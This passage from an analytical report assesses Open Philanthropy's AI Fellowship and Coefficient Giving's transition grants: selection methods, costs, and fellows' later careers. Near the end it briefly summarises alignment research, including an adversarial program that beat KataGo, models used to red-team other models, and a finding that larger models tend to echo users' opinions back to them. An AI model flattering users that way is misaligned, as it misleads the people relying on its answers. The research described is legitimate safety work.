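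That result depends on whether Gleave is counted, which is doubtful because he gave "value learning" as an emphasis of his research without saying whose values. Counting him makes it three out of six and lowers the probability to 7%. Under the wider rule, all six count, compared with three of the seven fellows in 2018, and the probability is about 5%. Open Philanthropy's own choices therefore probably moved towards alignment, but less than a comparison of the two whole classes suggests.

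Both rules depend on vocabulary as well as substance. Treutlein fails the strict one, though he was studying how to train models whose objectives would hold up in unfamiliar situations, a central problem in alignment. Ethan Perez (2020) fails both, though he wanted learning algorithms that could eventually answer questions people cannot, which is closely related to the problem of supervising systems more capable than their designers. Meeting the wider rule is also weak evidence of a fellow's motives, because many machine learning researchers work on robustness with no interest in alignment.

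Some profiles describe work that would make AI more powerful or easier to use. Aidan Gomez (2019) was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Cody Coleman (2020) wanted to reduce the cost of producing the best models. Open Philanthropy knew about the plans when it chose these fellows. The choices were consistent with the published criteria, which concerned AI's impacts in general and did not test for interest in alignment.

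### How this kind of selection can go wrong

An applicant can easily claim an interest in AI's long-term impact. Anyone could read the foundation's list of topics and describe an existing project in similar terms, and a student working on robustness would have to change very little. Such applicants aren't necessarily dishonest, since someone who has just read a persuasive article about AI risk may be sincere when applying but lose interest two years later.

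Applicants' claims to be interested in alignment may be of little help to a funder in predicting who would move into the field. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of 400 applicants would really move into alignment if they won a fellowship. If 90% of those 40 express a convincing interest, and so do half of the other 360, the funder has 216 convincing applicants. Only 36 of them, about 17%, would make the move, which is not much better than the 10% the funder would get by choosing at random.

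Now suppose the funder requires evidence that is harder to produce, such as several months already spent on alignment. If 40% of the 40 have this evidence and only 5% of the others do, 34 applicants remain and 16 of them, or 47%, are the right people. The funder's choices are much more accurate, but it has turned away 24 of the 40 people it wanted. Most of those 24 probably have not yet had a chance to try the subject. The AI Fellowship existed largely to reach students like them, so it could not rely on such evidence without becoming a different program.

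By 2022, Open Philanthropy had more of this evidence. Three fellows in that year's class, Chen, Jenner and Langosco, had already worked or interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, one of the groups Open Philanthropy named as working on alignment. None of the 30 earlier profiles lists any time there.

By its 2025 round, the Future of Life Institute also required its fellows to pledge half their gross pay, including half of any stock, to charity if, within two years of finishing, they joined a company racing to build AI with human-level or greater abilities without pushing for strong binding regulation. It named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Few people who expected to work at one of these companies would sign insincerely, since doing so could lose them half their pay. However, the pledge probably also deters committed students who believe they could do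 useful safety work there. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have asked for anything similar.

Reviewers can count an applicant's papers and recognize their university, but they have no comparable measure of careful reasoning. If nearly all the serious applicants also say they are interested in AI's long-term impact, reviewers will end up ranking them by their academic records, whatever weights the funder intended.

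University admissions work in much the same way, according to Gleave (2020) in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*. He had been involved in PhD admissions at Berkeley and wrote the guide before he became a fellow. In his view, research experience decides who gets into a top program, and reviewers judge it by publications and letters of recommendation. A colleague of his spent about eight minutes on each application, most of which were 20 to 30 pages long, and suspected that the average reviewer spent less.

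Most AI Fellowship applicants had already been through PhD admissions, so judging them again on papers and letters would largely have repeated the universities' work. Open Philanthropy could add most by assessing how well students reasoned about the effects of AI and how much they cared, which admissions committees ignore. It probably had time to do so. At eight minutes each, the 397 applications for the 2021 class would have taken one person about 53 hours, and the staff had months. Without an account of the process, nobody outside the foundation can tell how the staff used that time.

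The selections are consistent with a heavy reliance on academic standing. Three quarters of the 41 fellows were at four universities, with 12 at Berkeley, 11 at Stanford, and four each at MIT and Oxford. Several supervisors had more than one fellow. At Berkeley, Moritz Hardt advised or co-advised four and Jacob Steinhardt three. Chris Maddison, a fellow from the first class, was already co-supervising Dami Choi in Toronto when Choi joined the 2020 class.

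One innocent explanation is that these universities attract many of the best machine learning students. Another is that Steinhardt's lab was among the groups Open Philanthropy listed as working on alignment. Open Philanthropy did not publish where its applicants studied, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Stanford student had a better chance than an equally good one elsewhere. Still, reviewers can interpret a letter more easily when they know the professor's standards, so students of less familiar supervisors could have lost out even if the staff had no preference for famous universities.

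Selection by papers and recommendation letters might even have worked against students already interested in safety. Gleave warned that research on "beneficial AI" could be harder to publish and that mentors were often scarce. Mentors at the AI Safety Camp, a volunteer program, were often poorly placed to write recommendation letters. A student who spent a summer there could therefore have a weaker application than one who spent it in an ordinary machine learning laboratory, despite giving better evidence of commitment to safety.

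Choosing by academic record also tends to favor people who need the money least. In 2021 Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who already had funding, if the fellowship's mission and community appealed to them. Several fellows had other support or income around the time Open Philanthropy chose them. Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind as well as a student, Clare Lyle was a Rhodes Scholar at Oxford, and Lydia T. Liu had received a fellowship from Microsoft.

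For someone like this, an AI Fellowship may replace one source of income with another. The student could still gain a higher stipend, a research budget and contact with other fellows. A fellowship can also free students from a supervisor's grant that ties them to a particular project, which would matter a lot if the supervisor had no interest in alignment. But Gleave thought most supervisors would let students work on beneficial AI at least part-time, especially later in the PhD, so many fellows might have had enough freedom without the fellowship.

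The Future of Life Institute deals with this problem by letting current PhD students apply only if they would otherwise lack funding to work on existential safety. Open Philanthropy had no such rule, and the five fellows whose costs it shared with the institute are the clearest case of students who had another source of funding. The institute would have paid for them in full on its usual terms. Open Philanthropy's half may have brought them into its own community of fellows, but otherwise it mainly left the institute more money for other people.

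## How transition grants are awarded

Coefficient Giving asks applicants for a transition grant to submit a proposal and a personal statement of no more than 250 words each, a budget of up to half a page, a two-page CV and, if they have one, a university transcript. Applicants also answer a few other questions. When the organization was called Open Philanthropy, it allowed 500 words each for the proposal and the personal statement. It does not appear to have said why it halved the limit.

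Applicants do not need letters of recommendation, which AI Fellowship applicants had to arrange. This probably helps people who are changing careers. A management consultant may not know anyone who can judge their potential in AI safety, and asking a boss for a letter would reveal that they plan to leave. But without letters, staff have less independent evidence about an applicant and have to rely more on the CV and any conversation.

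### From application to decision

The foundation's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team, or GCRCB, runs the program. According to Open Philanthropy's *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team*, the evaluation varies widely between cases. Staff may send written questions, arrange a call or consult an outside adviser who knows the subject. By default, they can show an application to a few such advisers, but applicants can mark information as confidential to the staff. They occasionally pass an application to another funder, but only if the form asked the applicant about this.

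Coefficient Giving aims to review applications for transition grants within six weeks, and applicants who need a faster answer can say so. The same team normally allows eight weeks for other grants. Payment takes longer because the foundation must first collect the recipient's details and run checks. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it generally could not process a grant in fewer than five business days, even in an emergency. Someone with a fixed start date should probably apply at least two months ahead.

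Applicants seeking funding for a degree can apply before they have an offer of admission. They can cover several law schools and public policy programs in one application if they all lead to the same kind of career. Someone choosing between policy school and a history PhD has to submit two applications.

Coefficient Giving sets no maximum or minimum number of grants. It intends to fund every application that seems promising enough to clear its general bar for the program, the lowest standard at which it thinks a grant is worth the money. Unlike applicants for most scholarships, applicants therefore don't compete for a fixed number of places.

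Coefficient Giving does not say how high this bar is, but it gave a clue when it funded organizations that run career advising and fellowship programs. It estimated how many high-impact career changes each organization could bring about for its cost, then compared the result with its bar. Staff can't do this nearly as well for a single applicant, who either changes career or doesn't, as for an advising program, which might help 30 people in a year and have past results to show for it.

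### What the criteria test

Coefficient Giving's staff look first for people who have "deeply engaged" with questions about global catastrophic risk or the long-term future. Someone who has thought hard about these questions is more likely to stay in the field and to notice when a popular line of work is useless. A 250-word statement is weak evidence of such thought, just as a stated interest was for the AI Fellowship, so earlier work, a finished course or a piece of writing should count for more.

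Applicants also need skills that could let them make a substantial contribution, but they do not need results in alignment research. The relevant skills depend on the career they have in mind. For example, a good lawyer who wants to work on AI regulation does not need to know how to train a neural network.

The third requirement is a reasoned plan. Applicants have to explain how the degree, internship or period of study would help them enter a career, and how that career could reduce catastrophic risk. For example, someone who plans to become a machine learning engineer would also have to explain how that work could make AI safer.

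The foundation accepts that an applicant's plan may be "unlikely to work out", but wants evidence that the applicant has thought about it critically and in reasonable detail. This fits the foundation's willingness to back long shots. It also makes sense because careers rarely follow a plan written before the person has tried the work, so a plan shows someone's judgment better than it predicts their career. The drawback is that applicants who know people in the field can get help with their reasoning, and will look better than equally capable outsiders who worked alone.

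### Applicants who have other money

Finally, Coefficient Giving wants its money to make a difference, so it looks for applicants who cannot otherwise find enough funding, or whose existing funding comes with significant restrictions. A PhD student could qualify if they have to teach 20 hours a week for their university funding, or if their supervisor's grant determines their research topic. Staff may turn down a promising applicant who already has equivalent support from elsewhere.

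This can mean funding the weaker of two applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student with a full scholarship has a 30% chance of contributing to AI safety, and a transition grant would raise it to 31%. A second student can't afford the degree and has a 4% chance, which a grant would raise to 10%. The grant does six times as much good if it goes to the second student, because it adds six percentage points instead of one, even though the first student would still be three times as likely to contribute.

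The AI Fellowship, by contrast, was open to students who already had funding. That was reasonable if the main benefit was meeting the other fellows, since students with scholarships could gain as much from this as those without. A transition grant doesn't come with a class of fellows, so it does much less for someone who doesn't need the money.

An applicant's need for funding is hard to check. Applicants know more than the staff about what other funding they could get, and they have little reason to search for it before applying. If other funders also test for need, each may turn down an applicant in the belief that another will pay, leaving the applicant with nothing. Passing applications between funders reduces this risk, but only if the applicant agrees and the other funder is interested.

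### Applying the criteria to a physicist

One of Coefficient Giving's example applicants is a recent physics PhD who wants six months to study machine learning on their own and work on interpretability projects. The foundation says nothing more about this applicant, so the details below are invented.

**Engagement.** The physicist says she worries about AI and has read several books on it. This is some evidence of engagement, but her application would be much more convincing if she had spent her evenings on a course about AI risk and written a criticism of a published interpretability result, which the staff could ask her about on a call.

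**Ability.** Her doctorate is good evidence that she can do mathematics and finish a long research project. It is weaker evidence of whether she can train and inspect neural networks. If she has already reproduced a small published experiment, the staff can see that she has begun to learn those skills.

A plan to study for six months and then look for a job would be weak. Suppose she plans to spend two months on the curriculum, two reproducing known results and two on her own project, and to start applying to research groups in the fourth month. She argues that better interpretability tools could help developers detect a model's dangerous goals before they release it. If her project goes badly, she will look for work testing models for dangerous capabilities. Although she thinks she has only a one in four chance of getting a research job by the end, the staff might still like the plan because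 it would let her find out early if she is on the wrong path.

**Need.** An applicant with no other funding meets this criterion. If a training program has offered her a stipend to do the same work, the staff may turn her down even if the rest of her application is strong. An offer of a postdoctoral job in physics is different, because it would pay her to do something else. It is unclear whether the staff would expect her to live on her savings, because Coefficient Giving's published criteria mention funding from other sources but not savings.

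### Whom the foundation hoped to attract

When the program opened to people later in their careers, Open Philanthropy still expected graduate study to account for a large share of the grants, but the change brought in a different kind of applicant. An experienced engineer has no alignment results either, but has a long record of other work that staff can examine. Later-career applicants may also give up much more income. Someone who leaves a $200,000 job for six months on a $30,000 grant loses $70,000, which is fairly good evidence of sincerity, while a new graduate without a job offer would give up no salary by accepting the same grant.

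In December 2023 the foundation published a list of people it particularly wanted for AI governance. Julian Hazell (2023), in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We’d Like to See*, described twelve hypothetical applicants, partly on the basis of conversations with experts about which skills the field lacked. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Background | People Hazell wanted |
|---|---|
| Technical | A chip or cloud computing engineer; a machine learning researcher interested in evaluations; an information security specialist who could protect advanced AI systems from theft |
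| Policy and law | A Washington policy professional; a technology lawyer; a national security expert who knows about treaties; a specialist in technical standards |
| Research and writing | An academic who could found a university institute; an economist who studies growth; a biologist with biosecurity experience; a strong writer suited to journalism |
| General | Someone with at least ten years of professional experience who wants to move into policy |

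Eleven of the twelve already have a profession or an academic specialty, and only the writer could easily be a beginner. Some of the expertise would take many years to acquire, so paying a student to start from scratch would not fill the gap soon. The hardware engineer, for instance, would come from a company such as Nvidia or TSMC and work on ways to use chips to reduce risks from AI. A funder can move someone who already has that expertise into AI governance in months.

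Hazell stressed that the list was incomplete and that many people not on it could be promising. He added a short form for people who fitted a profile but did not want a grant yet, partly to find out who was available. It is unclear how many people applied as a result, or whether anyone fitting the twelve profiles received funding.

Coefficient Giving once gave a journalism student as an example of someone the program might fund, but by July 2026 it had dropped that example and removed a reference to journalism schools from the application instructions. It does not appear to have explained either change. The program's list of activities remains open-ended, so aspiring journalists can presumably still apply.

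### What happens when a recipient's income changes

Recipients must tell the foundation about other income they receive during the grant. Open Philanthropy explained how it would normally respond in a policy that was current in 2025. Coefficient Giving still warns recipients that it may change a grant's amount or dates. The policy includes an example of a $30,000 grant for six months of full-time study, or $5,000 a month. The third row below shows that example, and the other rows apply the same rules to the same grant.

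| What happens to the recipient | Usual response | Effect on the $30,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a full-time job after four months | Return money for the unused time | Recipient returns $10,000 |
| Joins a paid two-month training program | Pause the grant | It ends two months later, with no extra money |
| Works 20 hours a week elsewhere for the last two months | Extend the grant, or return money for the lost hours | It runs for seven months, or the recipient returns $5,000 |
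| Gets another grant for the same purpose, overlapping by two months | Return money for the overlap | Recipient returns $10,000 |

Staff can make exceptions. Recipients who also receive a grant from another funder may keep both if that funder confirms that it meant its grant to supplement the first. The foundation normally limits pauses and extensions to six months in total.

The rules for degrees are similar. Students who finish early or drop out should return the money for the remaining time, as far as their university allows. If a student withdraws temporarily or switches to part-time study, the foundation normally gives them more time but no more money. Students also have to report any other award above $1,000 for tuition or living costs, including pay for teaching or research assistance.

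These rules help with the problem of checking need, because an applicant who keeps hiding a scholarship breaks the terms of the grant. They also make a grant more like a salary than a prize. The physicist would not lose by taking a good job after four months, since she would keep the grant money for those months and start earning a salary. But she would have to return the rest, so if she had already spent the full $30,000, she would owe the foundation $10,000 just as she started work.

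### Leaving a job for a transition grant

Mathieu Putz, a member of the capacity building team when the foundation was still called Open Philanthropy, wrote that transition grants are one-off by default and that most recipients do not seem to reapply. When the program funds independent research, staff sometimes say that they are unlikely to renew the grant. Most grants last less than a year, and PhDs were the main exception he could think of.

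Putz thought this was reasonable because recipients know the terms when they accept. He guessed that most of them find a paid position in less than a year. He was well placed to judge, but the foundation does not appear to have published figures to confirm this, and an average would not help someone whose search took longer. A person who spends $5,000 a month and finds work nine months after leaving a job will need $15,000 of savings on top of a six-month grant.

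The risk is greater for someone who cannot easily return to their old career. A software engineer can probably find another engineering job after six months away, but a professor who resigns a permanent post may never get another. This may be why Coefficient Giving's example is a professor who takes a one-year sabbatical. A second grant also depends on the foundation's finances and priorities staying much the same. These can change suddenly, as they did when Open Philanthropy paused new longtermist funding in late 2022.

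Applicants can reduce these risks by waiting until they have a signed grant before resigning, asking their employer for unpaid leave, or requesting enough months to cover a job search as well as study. Recipients lose little by applying for jobs early, because if they find one they return only the money for unused time. Some can keep working or studying, because Coefficient Giving has also funded part-time study alongside a degree.

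### BlueDot's part in the 2026 evaluations

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that for the next several weeks it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and has its own transition grants. Coefficient Giving kept the final decision on every application. The announcement was still posted on July 2, but neither organization appears to have said whether or when the arrangement ended.

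BlueDot was new to funding career transitions. In March 2026, it was still designing a process for selecting people who were leaving their careers to work full-time on AI safety, according to its *The Bridge*. By April it had opened the program, but only to people in its network, such as those who had taken or taught its courses. It dropped this condition later that year, and BlueDot states in *Grants* that applicants for any of its funding need not have taken a course.

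BlueDot and Coefficient Giving want different things from applicants, which could have affected their joint evaluation. According to *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot generally does not fund master's degrees or PhDs, because it thinks most people have a more direct route into useful work. Coefficient Giving funds both. BlueDot also puts more weight on what applicants have done recently. In April, it told applicants to plan on meeting people, testing ideas and trying short projects, not "six months alone with a laptop". The physicist's self-guided curriculum might therefore have appealed to Coefficient Giving more than to BlueDot.

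BlueDot and Coefficient Giving also differ on need. Applicants to BlueDot only have to show that the money would improve the move, for example by letting them start sooner or attempt something more ambitious, even if they could make the move without a grant. This standard includes some people whom Coefficient Giving might exclude, such as an engineer who has been offered a smaller grant but could do much better work with a larger one. It also makes the decision harder, because almost anyone can describe a way more money would help.

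BlueDot supervises its recipients much more closely than Coefficient Giving does. They have to work on the transition full-time, send weekly updates and write a report at the end. Coefficient Giving requires its recipients to report changes in income and enrollment, but its published terms for transition grants do not mention weekly updates. BlueDot aims to decide in about two weeks, compared with Coefficient Giving's six. BlueDot cannot send money to some countries, including China and India. Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from any country, although it once noted that local laws might prevent it from making an award.

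### How much the program has spent

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have published totals for transition grants, but apparently not the number of grants, the acceptance rate or the typical grant size.

| Published total | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, February 2021, early-career funding | Two years | $1,766,373 |
| Open Philanthropy, February 2022, early-career funding | Two years | $4,830,145 |
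| Open Philanthropy, November 2024 | 2022–2024 | $6,759,767 |
| Good Ventures, November 2024 | 2022–2024 | $6,412,496 |
| Good Ventures, June 2025 | 2022–2025 | $7,486,651 |

The first amount comes from Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, and the second comes from its publication of the same title a year later. The later figures count grants from 2022 onwards under the program's new name. For the same years, Open Philanthropy reported a total about $347,000 higher than Good Ventures did. Other donors may have paid the difference, but neither organization explains it.

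Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* gives the most recent total, but it is unclear whether that total includes any of the early-career money from February 2022. The program had committed about $9.3 million by June 2025 if the total includes all of that money, and about $14.1 million if it includes none. These amounts cover work on all global catastrophic risks, so an evaluator can't use them to determine how much went to AI safety, or to alignment research specifically.

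BlueDot's figures allow a very rough guess at how many grants Coefficient Giving has made. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in 84 transition grants, an average of about $63,000. At that average, the $7.5 million in Good Ventures' latest total would have paid for about 119 grants. But BlueDot's grants generally start at $20,000 and rarely cover degrees, while Coefficient Giving funds everything from a few months of study to a PhD. If its average was $30,000, it made about 250 grants, and if $150,000, about 50.

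## What the AI fellows went on to do

Outsiders can trace many of Open Philanthropy's AI fellows, because universities and companies list their researchers and most researchers keep a public website. Deciding which careers count as successes is harder. A professor who studies why neural networks fail in unfamiliar situations may be doing what the foundation hoped for, or may be doing ordinary machine learning that happens to be useful for safety.

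### A rule for sorting careers

An evaluator can sort the fellows into four groups by their main work at the latest date for which there is public evidence.

- **Alignment or AI safety:** the person mainly does alignment research or other work on catastrophic risks from AI.
- **Related work:** the person mainly studies robustness, interpretability, fairness or AI policy, for reasons that need not involve catastrophic risk.
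- **General machine learning:** this includes capabilities research and running a company that builds AI products.
- **Other or unknown:** the person has left machine learning, or there is too little evidence to tell.

A strict definition of success counts only the first group. A broad definition adds related work.

Knowing someone's employer is not enough to assign them to a group. OpenAI has employed some people to make its models more powerful and others to study how to control them, so its researchers could belong in either the first group or the third. People also move between groups. Someone who did safety research for three years and then joined a product team would count as general machine learning today, even though their safety research may have been valuable.

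### Where the first two classes ended up

The table covers 12 fellows in detail, all seven from 2018 and five of the eight from 2019. Those five come first alphabetically by first name, so they were not chosen for their later success. The other 29 fellows have not been coded, so their absence from the count does not suggest that they left the field.

| Class | Alignment or AI safety | Related work | General machine learning | Other | Not coded |
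|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 3 (Berkenkamp, Fong, Raghunathan) | 3 (Brown, Janner, Maddison) | 1 (Gauthier) | 0 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 (Adebayo, Ilyas, Liu) | 2 (Gomez, Simchowitz) | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | – | – | – | – | 10 |
| 2021 | – | – | – | – | 5 |
| 2022 | – | – | – | – | 11 |
| **Total** | **0** | **6** | **5** | **1** | **29** |

None of the 12 fellows counts as a success under the strict definition, but six do under the broad one. At the latest known date, seven were working at universities and five at companies, two of which the fellows had helped to found.

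These totals depend heavily on what counts as related work. Aditi Raghunathan, now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is one example. In a 2024 biography for a machine learning conference, ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*, her goal is to make machine learning "more reliable and robust". In a newer one, TWIML's *Aditi Raghunathan*, she wants to find the root causes of failures in frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, and to improve their "reliability and safety". She held the same job both times, but a generous evaluator could move her into the first group based on the second biography.

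Andrew Ilyas, from the 2019 class, is another borderline case. He is a professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to the Future of Life Institute's page *Andrew Ilyas*. He writes there that people often cannot anticipate how AI models will fail until it is too late, and that making models more predictable is fundamental to a good long-term outcome. But he was answering the question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?", which prompts researchers to connect their work to that subject. His answer is good evidence that he takes the risk seriously, but weaker evidence that the risk determines what he works on.

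The strict total rises from zero to three of 12 if Raghunathan, Ilyas and Julius Adebayo, who runs an interpretability company, all count as safety researchers.

The broad total could be higher or lower. Lydia T. Liu joined Princeton as an assistant professor in 2024 and studies the theory of algorithmic decision-making and its effects on society, according to Princeton's page *Lydia Liu*. She still held the post in August 2026. Felix Berkenkamp works at the German engineering company Bosch on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Bosch's page *Felix Berkenkamp* lists keeping a system within safety limits while it learns among his interests. The latest dated evidence of his post is a February 2024 talk, *Towards real-world RL*. Both do work that could matter for advanced AI, but a funder concerned only with catastrophic risk might count neither,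 which would leave four of 12.

Counting Max Simchowitz would raise the total to seven. He mainly studies the theory of how robots learn, but he also describes an interest in how systems perform when conditions differ from those in their training. He was due to start as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon in January 2025. The broad success rate for the 12 could therefore be from 33% to 58%, even among people who agree about what the fellows do.

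### Fellows who built commercial AI

When Open Philanthropy chose Aidan Gomez in 2019, he was already well known for co-authoring the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. He was a doctoral student at Oxford and a student researcher at Google Brain, and he led a research group that offered mentorship and tried to connect universities with industry. In its profile of him, Open Philanthropy mentioned his "humanist stance" on machine learning and its risks.

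That same year he co-founded Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models. It had raised about $1.6 billion and was valued at just under $7 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder. In April 2026 Cohere announced that it would combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that Schwarz Group, a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, had committed $600 million in future financing. Gomez will lead the combined company, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*.

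The deal is part of an effort to give governments and businesses an alternative to American and Chinese AI companies. Some people would consider this good because it spreads control over the technology, while others would worry about another well-funded developer. Gomez's main work is building and selling AI, much as his plans to scale up neural networks had suggested.

Noam Brown has probably done more than any of the other 11 fellows to advance what AI systems can do. Before moving into machine learning, he developed algorithmic trading strategies and then studied algorithmic trading at the Federal Reserve. At Carnegie Mellon, he worked on programs that play poker, where players must reason about cards they can't see.

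In a 2026 lecture at Stanford, *RL for LLMs*, Brown recalled a 2015 match between his group's poker program, Claudico, and four top professionals. Over 80,000 hands, Claudico lost by an average of 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). By the time he became a fellow in 2018, Brown had built Libratus, which beat top players.

Brown continued his research in the same direction as a fellow and afterwards. His next program, Pluribus, won at multiplayer poker, and *Science* magazine named it a runner-up for its 2019 Breakthrough of the Year. TEDAI's *Noam Brown* also credits him as a co-developer of CICERO, a Meta system that played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level.

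Brown then joined OpenAI and helped create o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model does much more computation before it answers a question. In his Stanford lecture, Brown said there was a lot of room to spend more on each answer, because an answer from ChatGPT without reasoning cost less than a cent to produce, while companies were spending rapidly growing sums on training. Other leading developers soon followed, as Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* recounts.

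In 2025, Brown, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu produced a model that reached the gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a two-month sprint by the three, who used general reinforcement learning methods instead of tools built for mathematics. The model's answer to the sixth problem was that it could not solve it. Safety researchers would welcome such accurate reports of failure, but this one was a side effect of work to improve the model's reasoning.

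Michael Janner, from the same class as Brown, also went to OpenAI. As a new fellow, he wanted machines to solve problems as flexibly as people do. By April 2025 he was working on large language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. So two of the seven fellows in the first class ended up making OpenAI's systems more capable.

### Fellows who stayed close to safety

Raghunathan's career is much closer to what the foundation might have hoped for. She won her fellowship as a second-year student at Stanford, for work on provable reliability against adversaries. She finished her PhD in 2021, and her thesis won Stanford's Arthur Samuel prize. After a postdoc at Berkeley, she started her own group at Carnegie Mellon. Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* lists her as a 2022 early-career fellow of AI2050, a program that funds work on making AI beneficial.

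By 2024 Open Philanthropy was also funding her group, alongside Apple and Google. Someone at the foundation evidently still thought her work valuable six years after her selection. Its funding isn't an independent judgment of the fellowship's success, though, since it had also chosen her as a fellow.

As a student at MIT, Adebayo did safety-related research, looking for ways to guarantee that systems would be robust and fair and would protect privacy. He had already studied the interpretability of machine learning models for his master's degrees. He finished his PhD in 2022 and co-founded Guide Labs, where he was chief executive in March 2026.

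Most interpretability researchers study models that are already trained. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that this has produced plausible-looking explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. Guide Labs instead designs its models from the start so that people can inspect them. It has released a language model. According to MIT News's summary of a TechCrunch report, each token the model produces (roughly a word or part of one) can be traced to its origins in the training data.

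If the method works on the largest models, it could be important for alignment. But knowing which documents influenced an answer doesn't necessarily show whether a model has a dangerous goal, and Adebayo has a commercial interest in the claim that older methods have failed. His case also shows that fellows who found companies don't all belong in the same group as Gomez.

Ruth Fong has also continued to work on interpretability, though much of her job is teaching. She joined Princeton's teaching faculty in 2021. According to Princeton's *Ruth Fong*, she develops techniques for understanding trained models and designs models that are interpretable from the start.

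### Fellows whose work went elsewhere

Jon Gauthier had better access to leading AI companies than most of his class. Before his PhD he had spent time at Google Brain and OpenAI, where his advisers included Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. He could easily have become another capabilities researcher, but by July 2026 he was a postdoctoral scholar at the University of California, San Francisco, building models of how people understand and produce language and using them to explain brain activity. His fellowship may have been good for cognitive science, but it had little apparent effect on AI risk, good or bad.

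Chris Maddison is harder to classify, but his work fits general machine learning better than safety. He was a founding member of DeepMind's AlphaGo project before his fellowship and later became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, which lists him as on leave. He studies how the structure of real-world data affects the abilities that AI systems develop during training, and he wants to build AI for medicine and biology. His research on data structure could help people predict dangerous abilities, but he doesn't present it as safety research.

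Maddison also holds an early-career fellowship from AI2050, the program that chose Raghunathan, so a second funder interested in the long-term effects of AI picked two of the same seven people. This suggests that Open Philanthropy was good at finding promising researchers, although both funders may have been looking at the same strong academic records.

### Alignment researchers from the later classes

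The fellows best known for alignment research come from the last three classes. Four of them, Dan Hendrycks, Ethan Perez, Collin Burns and Adam Gleave, clearly belonged in the first group by 2023, though they may have changed jobs since. They are not in the table because adding only the famous members of a class would make it look much more successful than it was.

Hendrycks was a second-year student at Berkeley when he joined the 2020 class. He had been testing how well image classifiers perform on unfamiliar or corrupted pictures. Within months he and his colleagues released one of the tests of human values he had planned, a set of questions about justice, duties, virtues and other parts of ethics.

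They also released MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which had a far larger effect on the field. It became one of the standard measures of a language model's general knowledge, and AI companies used it to advertise their progress. A better measure of capability helps people who are worried about AI see how fast it is improving, but it also gives developers a target. Even the fellow most publicly associated with AI safety therefore did some work that an evaluator could classify as either safety or capabilities research.

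In 2022 Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. A year later it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. None of the 12 fellows in the table has had a comparable influence on public debate about AI risk.

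Gleave also co-founded a nonprofit, the alignment research organization FAR AI, in 2022. His earlier research had shown that an AI player could beat another by acting in a seemingly random way that confused its opponent. According to his Open Philanthropy profile, when he was selected he was investigating whether systems that outperform people at a narrow task have the same weakness.

Later that year Gleave and his colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go-playing system stronger than any human. The attacker was a poor Go player, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by steering it into positions that KataGo misjudged. The result is important for alignment because it shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still fail badly when someone looks for its mistakes. The experiment was under way before the fellowship began,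 so it is one of the clearest examples of a fellow carrying out an existing plan.

In early 2022 Perez, from the 2020 class, and researchers at DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies, far more than people could have found by writing every question themselves. By the end of that year he was at Anthropic, where he and his colleagues used language models to write tests for many other kinds of behavior. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them.

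Burns began his PhD at Berkeley in 2021. The next year he and three colleagues published a method of looking for a language model's beliefs in its internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Because a statement and its negation can't both be true, the method searches for a pattern in that activity that gives the two opposite answers. It doesn't require examples labeled with the correct answers.

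He then joined OpenAI. In late 2023 he and his colleagues studied training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people trying to supervise systems smarter than themselves. They trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, with some changes to the training method, GPT-4 did far better than the weaker model and came close to the level of GPT-3.5. Perez had described nearly the same supervision problem in his fellowship profile three years earlier. The result is encouraging, but the setup is easier than the real problem in some ways, since GPT-4 had probably learned a lot about these tasks from human text before this training.

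### Whether fellows changed direction

There is little sign in the 12 careers that fellows turned towards alignment after joining. When they joined, six of the 12 fellows had profiles that mentioned safety, reliability, robustness or interpretability, and the same six do related work now. None of the other six has moved into it.

If the two sets of six were unrelated, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 924. That figure overstates the evidence, because an evaluator who has read a fellow's old profile may interpret their current work in the same light. The groups are also wide enough to hide real changes. For example, Raghunathan's move from proofs about adversaries to the failures of frontier models may matter a great deal for alignment. Still, most fellows probably kept the broad interests they arrived with.

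A group of 12 is too small for a good estimate of how often fellows turn to alignment. None of the 12 had a profile that met the strict rule for alignment when selected, and on the cautious coding none now works mainly on alignment or safety. If each had an independent 20% chance of making that move, the probability that nobody did would be 7%; at 10% each, it would be 28%. The record is therefore evidence against a high rate of conversion but fits a low one. If Raghunathan alone were recoded as working mainly on alignment or safety, there would be one convert in 12, which is consistent with either rate.

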